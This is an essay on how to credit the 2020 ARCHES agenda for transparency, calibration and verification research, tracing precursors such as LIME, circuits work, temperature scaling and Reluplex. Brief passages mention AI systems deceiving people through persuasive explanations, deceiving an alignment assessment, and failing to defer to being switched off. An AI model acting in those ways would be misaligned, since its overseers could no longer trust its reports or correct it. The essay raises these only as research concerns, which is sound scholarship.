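# Crediting a research agenda whose items later became mainstream under other names: the case of ARCHES

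## What ARCHES proposed and what credit for a research agenda can mean

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), is a research agenda, a document that sets out problems for a field and gives reasons for working on them. Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Krueger worked at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. The agenda is about a hundred pages long. It covers 29 directions of AI research and explains how each might help keep AI from causing human extinction. CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*, is dated 30 May 2020, and the PDF is dated 11 June.

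The first three directions are transparency and explainability, calibrated confidence reports, and formal verification for machine learning systems. Researchers in 2026 work on all three, partly under newer names. This alone doesn't show that Critch and Krueger foresaw the field's direction in 2020 or helped to bring it about. Their list would also look prescient if it named problems people were already working on and that work continued, and the field might have pursued the same problems without the list.

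Interpretability, the usual name for transparency and explainability together, shows the difficulty. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 55.9% of AI safety papers from 2020 and 32.5% of those from 2025 as interpretability and understanding. The 2020 figure may be based on very few papers (19 out of 34 would give that share), and the number of papers on a topic can rise while its share falls. Even so, understanding models was not an obscure topic in safety research in 2020, the year ARCHES appeared. Verification was also on a research agenda before ARCHES. It is a section heading in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), but Stuart Russell and colleagues used the same heading in a 2015 agenda, and Critch and Krueger present Direction 3 of ARCHES as a way of addressing it.

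People also assign this kind of credit loosely in print. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) includes a short history of AI safety that describes interpretability as emerging from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda that Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. The same passage lists that agenda's five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. Interpretability is not among them, and Jason Yosinski and colleagues had already published tools for visualizing the inside of a neural network in 2015. Amodei and colleagues may still have encouraged interpretability research indirectly, but the order in which agendas appeared cannot establish that.

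### How ARCHES arranges its 29 directions

Critch and Krueger build ARCHES around delegation, in which people hand a task to an AI system. They sort cases by the number of human stakeholders and then the number of AI systems, so "single/multi" delegation means one human stakeholder and several AI systems. An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Within each case, they consider three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying to the system what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining hold of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down.

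The numbered directions fall into this grid as follows.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human, one AI system | 1–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 |
| One human, several AI systems | 13–16 | 17–20 | none of its own |
| Several humans, one AI system | 21 | 22–24 | 25 |
| Several humans, several AI systems | 26 | 27 | 28–29 |

Transparency, calibration and verification all belong to comprehension in the one-human, one-system case. This is the most crowded cell of the grid, and Critch and Krueger note that most earlier technical work relevant to catastrophic AI risk concerned one human and one system. They think this focus is too narrow. They argue that once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it and competitors will want to copy it, so there will soon be many people and many systems to consider. In a follow-up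 post from November 2020, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch attributed about half of his motivation for writing to the worry that one-to-one alignment research would not be enough.

Directions 1 to 3 cover the most familiar topics in ARCHES. A low mark on them would not settle how much credit Critch and Krueger deserve for less familiar directions, such as Direction 22, which is about modelling how a committee deliberates.

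The main new concept in ARCHES is prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of humans could then stop or reverse the effects. Such a system need not be more intelligent than people in general, just as a virus can destroy a large organism without being more intelligent than it. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. They give much the same reason for working on transparency, calibration and verification, which is that developers need to find out that a system is prepotent or misaligned before they deploy it.

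### The three directions in plain words

Transparency means methods for inspecting the inner workings of an AI system. Explainability means methods for showing what its decisions depend on, so that a person can tell which change in the input would have changed the outcome. Critch and Krueger compare the purpose to that of business record-keeping. Companies have to keep records that tax authorities can inspect, and AI systems might have to keep internal records that let overseers spot undesirable patterns of reasoning before they cause harm.

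The text under this heading is much narrower than the heading. ARCHES suggests measuring how explainable a system is and using the measure as an objective or constraint in training. It also suggests work on explanations in ordinary language. The technique it discusses produced after-the-fact rationalizations that did not always match how the system had reached its decision, and Critch and Krueger wanted explanations faithful to the actual reasoning in each instance. They warn that training a system to give explanations that merely convince people in effect trains it to deceive them whenever it has made a mistake.

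Direction 2 concerns calibration. A system is calibrated if, for every value of *p*, a share *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct. Critch and Krueger give the example of a system that assigns probabilities to a database of statements. Roughly 90% of the statements it assigns a probability between 89% and 91% should be true. Calibration differs from accuracy. A system that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

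Critch and Krueger regard calibrated confidence as a subproblem of transparency. A powerful AI system with little confidence that its decisions match what people want could shut down, act conservatively, or request more human oversight. More ambitiously, developers could use a confidence-reporting system to estimate the probability that another AI system is aligned. Critch and Krueger make this proposal conditional on having a definition of alignment exact enough to assign a probability to.

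Formal verification is proof that a system meets a mathematically stated specification. For an image classifier, a typical specification is that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. A proof covers every such change, while testing covers only the changes that are tried. The argument for Direction 3 starts from a question that nobody wants to answer by experiment: "will this system overthrow human society after it is deployed?" Bridge builders use physics to work out a limit on the load instead of loading the bridge until it falls, and their reasoning exposes the assumptions on which safety depends.

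Critch and Krueger also make narrower proposals here. They recommend proofs that rely on as little unproven software as possible, since a fault in the program that checks a proof can make the proof worthless. They want formal statements of safety criteria at the scale of a whole society, and expect this to need help from other research directions, such as models of human cognition. They also suggest withholding some of the specifications from developers, because developers who can run every automated check during design may fix only the faults that the checks detect. When the stakes are very high, they would always reserve some criteria for the final decision on deployment.

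### What Critch and Krueger claimed for the list

ARCHES claims less for itself than a later admirer might. The abstract calls its 29 research directions "contemporary", and for each one the paper cites existing work that researchers could build on and apologizes for covering that work so incompletely. The directions come from conceptually diverse areas of AI, and the paper predicts that people will pursue many of them for reasons unrelated to extinction. It says explicitly that it does not argue for any order of priority. Its stated purpose is to illustrate how researchers already worried about existential safety might begin to think about it technically. On his web page for ARCHES, Critch wrote that the goals were to represent the many ways in which AI research relates to existential safety and to introduce the concept of prepotence. He added that the document was "very far from an authoritative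 or final statement".

Critch and Krueger also write in the introduction that it is very difficult to forecast whether a given research direction will raise the risk to society, but that researchers may still be able to steer their work in safer directions. This passage is easy to misread. The forecast they decline to make is about risk, and they make no prediction there about how many people will be working on transparency in 2026.

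ARCHES declined to rank its research directions, so it would be odd to mark it down because only some of them flourished, or to count each one that did as a successful prediction. In the follow-up post, Critch separates research "areas", topics on which groups of people already work and publish, from the "directions" in which he would like those areas to move. On that usage, steering transparency research means changing where it goes, and growth alone is not what Critch meant by success. A transparency literature ten times the size, written entirely to speed up product development, would be no evidence of steering.

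ARCHES had modest aims, but a document can influence people its authors never had in mind. Readers did treat it as a programme of work. Rohin Shah called it a "research agenda" when he summarized it for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research. Elsewhere in 2020, Critch also made explicit predictions about which areas would remain neglected, and those can be scored as such. The authors' aims make it unfair to hold certain failures against them, but the list's effect has to be judged by what other researchers did.

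### Five verdicts on a list

"The list deserves credit" can mean several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. There are five kinds of evidence available: dates, wording, citations, forecast scores and counterfactual reasoning (about what would have happened if the list had not appeared).

| Verdict | Test | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | Did the list cause researchers to do work they would otherwise have done later, differently or not at all? | Counterfactual reasoning, with citations as leads |
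| Made respectable | Did the list help people to take up a topic, or admit to a motive, that they had avoided for the sake of their reputation? | Citations, wording and counterfactual reasoning |
| Codified | Did the list collect and organise work already under way? | Dates and wording; citations, for whether anyone used the arrangement |
| Anticipated | Did the list name a line of work before it grew, in terms that could have proved wrong? | Dates, wording and forecast scores |
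| Coincided | Would a comparable list by somebody else have matched later research just as well? | Forecast scores set against a base rate |

Steering is the strongest claim to credit and the hardest to support, because it depends on what researchers would have done without ARCHES. Dates can rule out some cases, since ARCHES cannot have steered work that was finished before it came out, although it may have changed what those researchers did next. A citation shows that a researcher knew of ARCHES, or wanted readers to think so, but it doesn't show that the researcher would otherwise have done different work.

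The verdict "made respectable" comes from Critch's account of earlier agendas. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he credits Amodei's and Russell's agendas with making it "normal" for computer scientists to talk about safety. In the November post, he describes a similar effect as a purpose of technical research. If computer scientists publish a workable method for making decisions explainable, for example, companies find it harder to tell a regulator that nobody can meet a demand for explanations, and the demand gains legitimacy.

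ARCHES can hardly have made transparency a respectable topic, since people were already publishing on it without embarrassment. Many computer scientists did avoid giving extinction as a reason for the work, though this was changing too. Critch's rough impression was that at least 30% of the people he might talk to at a large machine-learning conference would now grant that the risk could be real, up from about zero six years earlier. He was describing polite conversations, and his figure included people who thought extinction was inevitable and saw no point in resisting it. If he was even roughly right, most of that shift happened before ARCHES was published.

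Codifying can be useful work. A newcomer in 2020 could find separate papers on calibration and on shutting systems down, with nothing to connect them to each other or to existential risk. The delegation grid connected them, but whether that was useful depends largely on whether anybody went on to use the grid.

An agenda can anticipate later research without influencing it, so a lack of citations is not evidence against anticipation. But a claim of anticipation does require a comparison with the base rate, meaning how often comparable items grow or find a match in later papers, whoever lists them. Somebody who copied 29 session titles from the programme of a machine-learning conference in 2020 would probably find people working on most of them six years later. If Directions 1 to 3 did no better than such a list would have, the right verdict is that they coincided with later research.

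Several verdicts can be true at once. A list may codify old work and, by doing so, steer new work. But one verdict can weaken the evidence for another. If ARCHES caused an area to grow, the growth is poor evidence that its authors could predict, because they helped cause it.

None of the verdicts amounts to praise, either, because a research agenda could steer a field and still leave the world worse off. Critch and Krueger warn that transparency tools might let engineers build more complex systems than they otherwise could, and then fail to work on the most dangerous ones. Daniel Filan made a related objection in the replies to Critch's post, arguing that many demands for accountability will be unjust or ineffective, so researchers should lend legitimacy only to the ones that deserve it.

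### Labels and specific proposals

The verdict also depends on which parts of the text one judges. Each direction has a label, the broad name in its heading, and under it are specific proposals, which are precise enough that later work could fail to match them. The label "transparency and explainability" would have a match in 2026 unless a large research area had been nearly abandoned, so a match is very weak evidence of foresight. One specific proposal requires explanations in ordinary language to be faithful to the reasoning behind each decision, and a great many papers on transparency do not meet that requirement.

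The gap is as wide for Directions 2 and 3. A paper that makes an image classifier's confidence scores more accurate matches the label of Direction 2, but does nothing to help build a system that reports the probability that another system is aligned. Any proof about a neural network's behaviour matches the label of Direction 3, but work matches the proposal to withhold specifications only if someone keeps formal criteria from the developers and then uses them to decide on deployment. Secret test questions, now familiar in AI evaluation, share the reasoning behind that proposal but involve no proof, so counting them as more than a partial match would be generous.

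One direction can therefore receive two verdicts. The label "transparency" might merit only "codified" or "coincided" while the proposal about faithful explanations merits "anticipated". The label could also deserve more credit than the proposal, if the heading drew people into a field where they ignored the text under it. A precisely worded proposal may still not be original. When Critch and Krueger ask for faithful explanations, they quote Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues, who had suggested in 2016 that future models might look deeper into a network and begin to explain its internal mechanism.

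## Evidence from dates: the work that existed before June 2020

If somebody did the work before a list came out, the list did not originate it. Comparing dates is a fairly easy way to check this for ARCHES, and the other kinds of evidence are hard to interpret without knowing what researchers already had in 2020. This precursor check has four steps.

1. Fix the date. For ARCHES it is 30 May 2020, the day of CHAI's announcement, and anything published earlier can count as a precursor.
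2. State the problem without its name. A search for "explainability" misses people who had the same problem and called it something else. "Find out which parts of the input a model's answer depends on" is a statement one can search with.
3. Search backwards. Start with the works the agenda cites, go on to the works those papers cite, and stop when the trail no longer meets the statement.
4. Record the earliest work that meets the statement, and note whether it meets all of it or only part.

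Critch and Krueger did part of the third step themselves in the "Actionability" passages, where they cite earlier work. The passages for Directions 1 to 3 cite 34 works, none later than 2018 and 26 of them from 2015 to 2018. The preface to ARCHES cites something from 2019, so they were still adding references that year, but their lists for these three directions seem to reflect the field as it was in 2018.

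A search that stopped at those lists would therefore miss about a year and a half of publications. The gap also suggests that Critch and Krueger drafted the passages well before publishing them. If so, it would be a little harsh to use a paper from late 2019 as proof that they failed to anticipate something. Only the publication date matters for judging whether ARCHES had any effect, since few people could have acted on it before then.

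Starting from an agenda's own citations creates a bias against authors who cite generously, because they supply the evidence of earlier work themselves, while authors who cite nobody look original until someone checks.

### Transparency

Researchers had working techniques for both parts of this problem: finding out what a model's answer depends on, and what happens inside the model when it produces the answer.

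Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, addressed the dependence part with a method called LIME. It explains one prediction at a time and needs no access to the model's internals. Suppose a classifier has decided that a newsgroup post is about atheism. LIME generates many variants of the post with words missing at random and runs the classifier on each of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which each word's weight represents how strongly the presence of that word pushes the classifier towards "atheism". Variants that closely resemble the original post count for more in the fit, and a cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short enough to read. In symbols, the explanation of a prediction *x* is

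$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the classifier, *g* is a candidate explanation, *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* on inputs near *x* (the weighting π decides what counts as near), and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post gave heavy weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that could not be detected from its test score.

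A LIME explanation holds only near one input. If the model behaves very irregularly even there, no weighted sum will imitate it well, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how closely the sum matches the model and showing users the estimate. By April 2019 the method was established enough to attract critics. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined the uncertainty that LIME's random sampling introduces into its explanations.

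The technique on ARCHES's list for looking inside the network is feature visualization, which Chris Olah and colleagues described in *Feature Visualization* (2017). One picks a neuron, gives the network an image of random noise, and uses calculus to find the small change to each pixel that would make the neuron respond more strongly. One makes those changes and repeats the process until the noise has turned into a picture of whatever the neuron responds to. Google Research's short announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), reports that the pictures from one image classifier showed edges in the early layers, then textures, patterns, and parts of objects.

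Without constraints, the process produces a noisy image that excites the neuron but looks like nothing. So researchers penalize fine-grained noise, require that the picture still excite the neuron after a small shift or rotation, or steer the search with a separate model of natural images. The last option gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to know which parts came from the network under study. A single picture can also mislead. One neuron appeared to detect the tops of dogs' heads, but when the researchers generated a deliberately varied set of pictures, they found that it responded mainly to fur. It also fired for a spoon of roughly the right colour and texture.

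*Feature Visualization* credits the core idea to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009, eleven years before ARCHES. It also notes that the field had no standard terminology and that some papers had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution, the study of which part of an input causes a response. Someone searching by name could easily record the wrong precursor.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which falls in the gap after 2018, opened a series of articles on "circuits" inside an image classifier. It is dated 10 March 2020, 81 days before CHAI's announcement, and the ARCHES list for Direction 1 does not include it. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made three claims that they called speculative: that the basic units of a network are features, which correspond to single neurons or combinations of them; that the weights between features form circuits that people can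 read as algorithms; and that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks.

Their best-developed example was a family of neurons that detect curves. They gave seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves. They borrowed some from neuroscience, such as rotating an image and watching one neuron stop firing as the neuron for the next orientation starts. The most demanding argument was a reconstruction in which they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm. The result behaved much like the original.

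Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the main obstacle was polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the classifier responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has 25 possible connections to disentangle. They hoped that somebody might find a way to separate the meanings, or to train networks that don't mix them.

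*Zoom In* was published before ARCHES and set out a programme for what people now call mechanistic interpretability, with examples and a list of difficulties. ARCHES is less specific on this branch of transparency research. Its Direction 1 mentions inspecting the inner workings of a system but doesn't propose reading algorithms from individual weights.

### Calibration

Work on calibration, which means making the confidence a model reports match how often it is right, goes back decades. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trace their diagrams of confidence against accuracy to a 1983 paper by DeGroot and Fienberg, and their preferred remedy to a 1999 paper by Platt. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported in 2005 that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks, but Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true.

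Their measure was the expected calibration error, which Naeini and colleagues had introduced in 2015. Sort a model's *n* answers into *M* bins according to the confidence it gave. In each bin *B*, take the difference between the share of right answers, acc(*B*), and the average confidence, conf(*B*). Then average the differences, giving each bin weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

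$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right. It gives the other 100 with 60% confidence, and 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. Because an average can hide a large gap in one bin, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error for high-risk uses. This is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.20.

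The increase in overconfidence has a plausible mechanism. The usual training objective rewards a model for putting high probability on the right answer, so a large network that already gets nearly all its training examples right can still improve its score by becoming more confident about them. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, Guo and colleagues saw test error fall from 29% to 27% during a phase of training in which the network's probabilities were getting worse. They said they could not claim to have shown the cause.

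Their remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts the raw scores a classifier computes for each possible answer before it reports probabilities. It divides all the scores by one number, *T*, and converts them into probabilities as usual. If *T* is greater than 1, the probabilities move closer together, which lowers the model's stated confidence. The order of the answers does not change, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the *T* that gives the best probabilities on examples they kept out of training.

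Suppose each question in the example above had two possible answers. The best single value of *T* is then about 2.4, which lowers the 90% reports to about 71% and the 60% reports to about 54%. The error drops from 0.10 to about 0.035. The overconfident bin is now nearly right, but the reports in the bin that was already right are now too low, because a single *T* changes both bins.

Temperature scaling worked surprisingly well. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, it reduced the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%, and methods with many more parameters usually did no better. Researchers have kept studying the technique, most recently in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026). It assumes that the examples used to choose *T* resemble those the model will be used on, which matters a good deal for ARCHES. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes a large comparison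 from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed.

Direction 2 of ARCHES cites Guo and colleagues, along with six other recent papers on improving calibration, as existing work to build on.

### Formal verification

The problem is to prove that a network's output stays within an allowed range for every input in a given set. Three of the works that ARCHES cites prove different kinds of things.

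*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) started from the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Simplex begins with numbers that break some of the limits and corrects those numbers one at a time. Most of a neural network is linear and would fit this method. The exception is the ReLU, a function inside each neuron that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. One can split each ReLU into two cases, positive and negative, but a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of cases, a 91-digit number.

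Reluplex splits each ReLU into an input variable and an output variable, and at first lets their values be inconsistent. When they are, the algorithm changes one to fit the other. This may break an equation elsewhere, which the algorithm then repairs. It considers the ReLU's two cases separately only if the same pair has needed repair five times.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose output always equals its input, asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. The algorithm starts with every variable at zero, which makes the output too low, so it raises the output to 0.5. This makes a hidden neuron's values inconsistent, and fixing them breaks the neuron's link to the input. After a few more repairs, the input is also 0.5, which shows that the answer is yes without splitting any ReLU. To prove a safety property, one asks whether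 any input can violate it. If the algorithm establishes that none can, the property holds.

The main test of Reluplex used 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had handled perhaps 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex showed that 42 of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Another property, about distant and slow intruders, held for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing to establish. The algorithm ran out of time on the other four. A third property was false for 35 networks, though Katz and colleagues concluded that the behaviour was acceptable. They also admit that their program used rounded arithmetic for speed, so it did not strictly guarantee its conclusions. Work on the method continues, for example in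 *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which covers convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, gave up exact answers in exchange for speed and generality. They express a property as a quantity that must not rise above zero, and then look for the worst case:

$$\max_{x \in S} \; c^{\top} f(x) + d$$

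Here *S* is the set of allowed inputs, *f* is the network, and *c* and *d* encode the property. Finding the true maximum is too hard in general, so they calculate an upper bound on it. To do this, they allow the equations linking one layer to the next to be violated, with a penalty for each violation. A real run of the network violates no equations and so has no penalty. Every real run is therefore still among the options, and the maximum over the enlarged set can't be lower than the true one. Relaxing the equations also splits the problem into small pieces that are easy to solve, mostly one neuron at a time. Adjusting the penalties lowers the bound.

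Any choice of prices gives a valid ceiling, so the calculation can stop at any point, which is why Critch and Krueger call it an "anytime" algorithm. A ceiling of −0.2 proves the property, but a ceiling of 0.3 is inconclusive because the true worst case might still be −0.1. Unlike Reluplex, the method works for activation functions other than ReLUs, and it has been used to bound how often small changes to an image could fool classifiers. By March 2019 there were enough of these methods for a survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*.

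The third example is Certigrad, a system for training machine learning models. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) observed that bugs in training code are hard to find because, when a model learns badly, the cause may be a bug or poor data. They wrote Certigrad in Lean, a language for writing programs, theorems and proofs together. Gradients determine how training adjusts a model, but when the model involves random choices, the software can only estimate them from samples. Their main theorem is that these estimates are unbiased, meaning that they equal the true gradient on average.

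Their small demonstration shows how the method catches mistakes. A programmer computing the derivative of a function writes 1/(1 + eˣ). Halfway through the attempted proof, the remaining goal in Lean is to prove that this equals eˣ/(1 + eˣ). The two expressions aren't equal, so there is a bug, and the right-hand side happens to be the correct formula.

The Certigrad theorem does not show that a trained model will do anything sensible. A developer could train a harmful model with the software and still get unbiased gradients. The proof also relies on assumed mathematical facts and on an outside library for matrix arithmetic, which Selsam and colleagues did not verify. ARCHES calls the system an "automated proof assistant" for proofs "about system performance", which overstates both the automation and the scope of the proofs. People built the proofs interactively, with some automated help,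 and proved a fact about training code.

All three labels had an active literature before June 2020, and the newest entries on the ARCHES lists were already two years old. Given these dates, ARCHES can be credited at most with codifying the labels.

### Six specific proposals

It is fairer to test the text under the labels than the labels themselves. Six proposals in that text are precise enough to check, and the middle column of the table restates each one without its usual name.

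| Proposal in ARCHES | What an earlier work would have to do | Precursor before June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanations | Require explanations that reflect the reasoning behind each decision, and reject ones designed to convince | Partial |
| Transparency in training | Use a measure of how understandable a model is as a goal or constraint in training it | Yes |
| Probability of alignment | Give a calibrated probability, before deployment, that a system is aligned | None found |
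| Caution at low confidence | Have a system hand over, hold back or shut down when it is unsure | Yes |
| Formal arguments before deployment | Treat proof as a condition of putting a system to use | Yes, in aviation |
| Withheld specifications | Keep formal criteria from developers and use them as an independent test | Partial |

No published source appears to have graded these proposals against earlier work, so the right-hand column is a judgement, based mostly on works that ARCHES cites and closely related works. A "yes" is fairly safe because it needs only one good example, but a single overlooked paper would overturn a "none found".

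The demand for faithful explanations predates 2020. Ribeiro and colleagues called fidelity an essential criterion in 2016, and the suggestion that ARCHES quotes from Hendricks and colleagues dates from the same year. LIME provides a weaker kind of fidelity, though. It requires the explanation to predict what the model would do with similar inputs, and two models can agree on all of those while computing their answers differently. The circuits in *Zoom In* come closer to the actual computation, but they describe how a network computes a feature and do not explain particular decisions in ordinary language. None of these works combines the requirements as ARCHES does or includes its warning about training systems to deceive.

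When Critch and Krueger propose transparency as a training objective in ARCHES, they cite a precursor, a 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues. They suggest changing a system's objective or architecture so that human inspectors can follow it. Networks had also already been trained to be easy to verify. Dvijotham and colleagues describe two groups that had done this, Kolter and Wong, and Raghunathan and colleagues, and *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) took up the same idea. ARCHES adds some suggestions about what to measure, such as reusing software that tracks the state of a dialogue to judge automatically whether an explanation is understandable. It also suggests rewarding explanations that help people predict what will happen next, which psychologists had found people prefer. These suggestions are narrower than anything in the works ARCHES cites, and finding precursors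 for them would need a separate search.

The calibrated probability of alignment is the proposal with the best claim to be original. The calibration papers on the ARCHES list, including the one by Guo and colleagues, deal with large sets of questions whose answers can be looked up. A researcher can take 100 confident classifications and count how many were right. Nobody has 100 comparable deployments of a powerful AI system, and people might not survive a wrong answer about one of them to record it.

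Critch and Krueger illustrate the problem with an investor, Alice, who discovers that only 65% of the investments Bob sold with "over a 95% chance of doubling" did double, and discounts his next promise accordingly. Charlie has no track record, so she has to judge him by how well he has done his research. A system that reports the probability that another system is aligned would at first have no track record either. ARCHES also mentions a possible side effect, that a system capable of planning might deceive the assessment, and temperature scaling does not help with that. The proposal may lack a precursor partly because nobody knew how to begin, and that kind of originality is easier to achieve.

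Earlier work had already proposed that systems should act cautiously when their confidence is low. Guo and colleagues say that a diagnostic network with low confidence should pass control to human doctors, citing medical work from 2012, and that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network is uncertain about an obstacle. These examples concern uncertainty about facts. ARCHES extends the idea to uncertainty about whether a decision is what people want, but it cites earlier work for this too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied an "off-switch game" in 2016, in which a machine must decide whether to defer to a human who may want to turn it off, and Carey showed in 2017 that a machine with badly chosen prior beliefs can fail to defer when it should.

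People in aviation already regarded formal argument as a condition of deployment. Katz and colleagues write that proving the absence of erroneous alerts is "paramount for certifying the system" for safety-critical use. Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they considered insufficient for a network because it accepts a continuous range of inputs. ARCHES applies the principle to any powerful AI system. This is a much larger step, because an aircraft has only five possible advisories and engineers can write down which ones are wrong in a given position. Critch and Krueger mention the view that social media should have had a comparable assessment before its release, given its potential effect on elections, but it is far from clear what theorem would need to be proved in that case. They also predict that institutions will come to expect such arguments,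 and a forecast of this kind has no precursor in the ordinary sense.

Withheld specifications apply an older idea from machine learning, where researchers routinely judge a model on data it did not see in training. Critch and Krueger acknowledge the borrowing. They treat the developers as the learning algorithm and the withheld specifications as the test data. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Dvijotham and colleagues had also discussed held-out tests, but to argue that safety-critical systems need proofs as well. ARCHES combines the two by withholding some of the criteria for the proofs, which none of the verification papers described here does.

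The proposal conflicts with one of the works cited under the same research direction. Selsam and colleagues' method requires programmers to see the full specification while they write, because the failing proof leads them to the bug, and a hidden specification can't help them in this way. Critch and Krueger would presumably divide the specifications, using some for building and others for judging, but ARCHES doesn't discuss how many to withhold.

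### Steering work that already exists

If work on a topic predates an agenda, the agenda did not invent the topic, but it may still have steered research on it. Someone looking for earlier work on neural-network calibration in 2016 would have found reliability diagrams from 1983, Platt's method from 1999 and a 2005 finding that neural networks were well calibrated, and might have concluded that an agenda had nothing to add. But the networks had changed, and the 2005 finding no longer held. In 2017, Guo and colleagues published a remedy that was Platt's method with one parameter instead of two. An agenda that had persuaded someone to measure calibration again in 2016 would have changed the course of research on a problem more than thirty years old.

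ARCHES could have influenced what researchers chose to work on in any of the three directions. A researcher who already worked on image classifiers might have read Direction 2 and wondered how to calibrate a judgement about alignment. Verification specialists might have turned from aircraft to larger systems. ARCHES had no part in Reluplex, temperature scaling or the first circuits essay, but the dates don't rule out that somebody joined the circuits project in the autumn of 2020 after reading in ARCHES that transparency might matter for human survival.

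## Evidence from wording: telling a renamed problem from a new one

Researchers often rename problems, and they also give old names to new ones, so somebody comparing ARCHES with the papers of 2026 can mistake two problems for one because they share a name, or one problem for two because it has two names. Psychologists call the first error the jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike wrote about in 1904, and the second the jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley wrote about in 1927.

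The jingle fallacy makes a list look better than it is. Critch and Krueger used "transparency" for inspecting the inner workings of an AI system, so counting a 2026 paper about whether companies disclose their training data would credit ARCHES with a false match. The jangle fallacy can make the list look better or worse. The list looks original if a searcher misses a precursor because it has an older name, and it looks as though nobody pursued it if the searcher misses later work because it has a newer name.

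### A test for renamed problems

This test is a working rule, not an established method. Two bodies of work address the same problem under different names if the answer to all three of the following questions is yes.

1. Do they ask the same question, once one restates it without either name?
2. Would the same result count as success in both?
3. Does an unbroken chain of papers lead from the old name to the new one, each building on the one before?

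The word "laundering" in American court opinions shows how this works. It had meant washing and came to include the illegal transfer of money. Soni, Lerman and Eisenstein (2020) identified the change in *Follow the Leader*, where they searched 3.9 million court opinions for words whose meaning had changed. An early example of the new use is a federal appeals court's 1975 opinion in *United States v. Rauhoff*, which mentions $15,000 "as part of the 'laundering' process". The court put the word in quotation marks, which Soni and colleagues think may indicate a metaphor.

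Laundering clothes and laundering money fail every part of the test. In a case about a laundry, a court might ask whether the shirts came back damaged, while in a case about money it asks whether somebody disguised where the money came from. Success means a clean shirt in one and an untraceable payment in the other. There is also no chain between them, because a judge doesn't need the shirt cases to decide the money case.

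Suppose a court in 1950 had convicted a man of running stolen money through a shop's accounts to make it look like takings, and the opinion never used the word "laundering". The question and the criminal's idea of success would be the same as in 1975. If a later opinion cited the 1950 one and called the scheme laundering, that citation would connect the earlier case to the later name. A historian who had only counted uses of the word would date the practice 25 years too late.

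If two groups ask the same question and agree on what success is, but no papers connect them, they probably arrived at the problem independently. This match could support the conclusion that ARCHES anticipated the later work, but not that ARCHES steered it. A chain of citations can also lead from one problem to a different one. Researchers may begin by asking what a model's answer depends on and, after ten years of citing each other, be asking how to make users comfortable with the answer.

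For Direction 1, whether a later problem is renamed or new depends a lot on what counts as success. Two groups may both ask why a model gave a certain answer, but only one may require, as Critch and Krueger did, that the explanation match what the model did.

The chain is usually the hardest part to check, since authors sometimes use an idea without citing where it came from.

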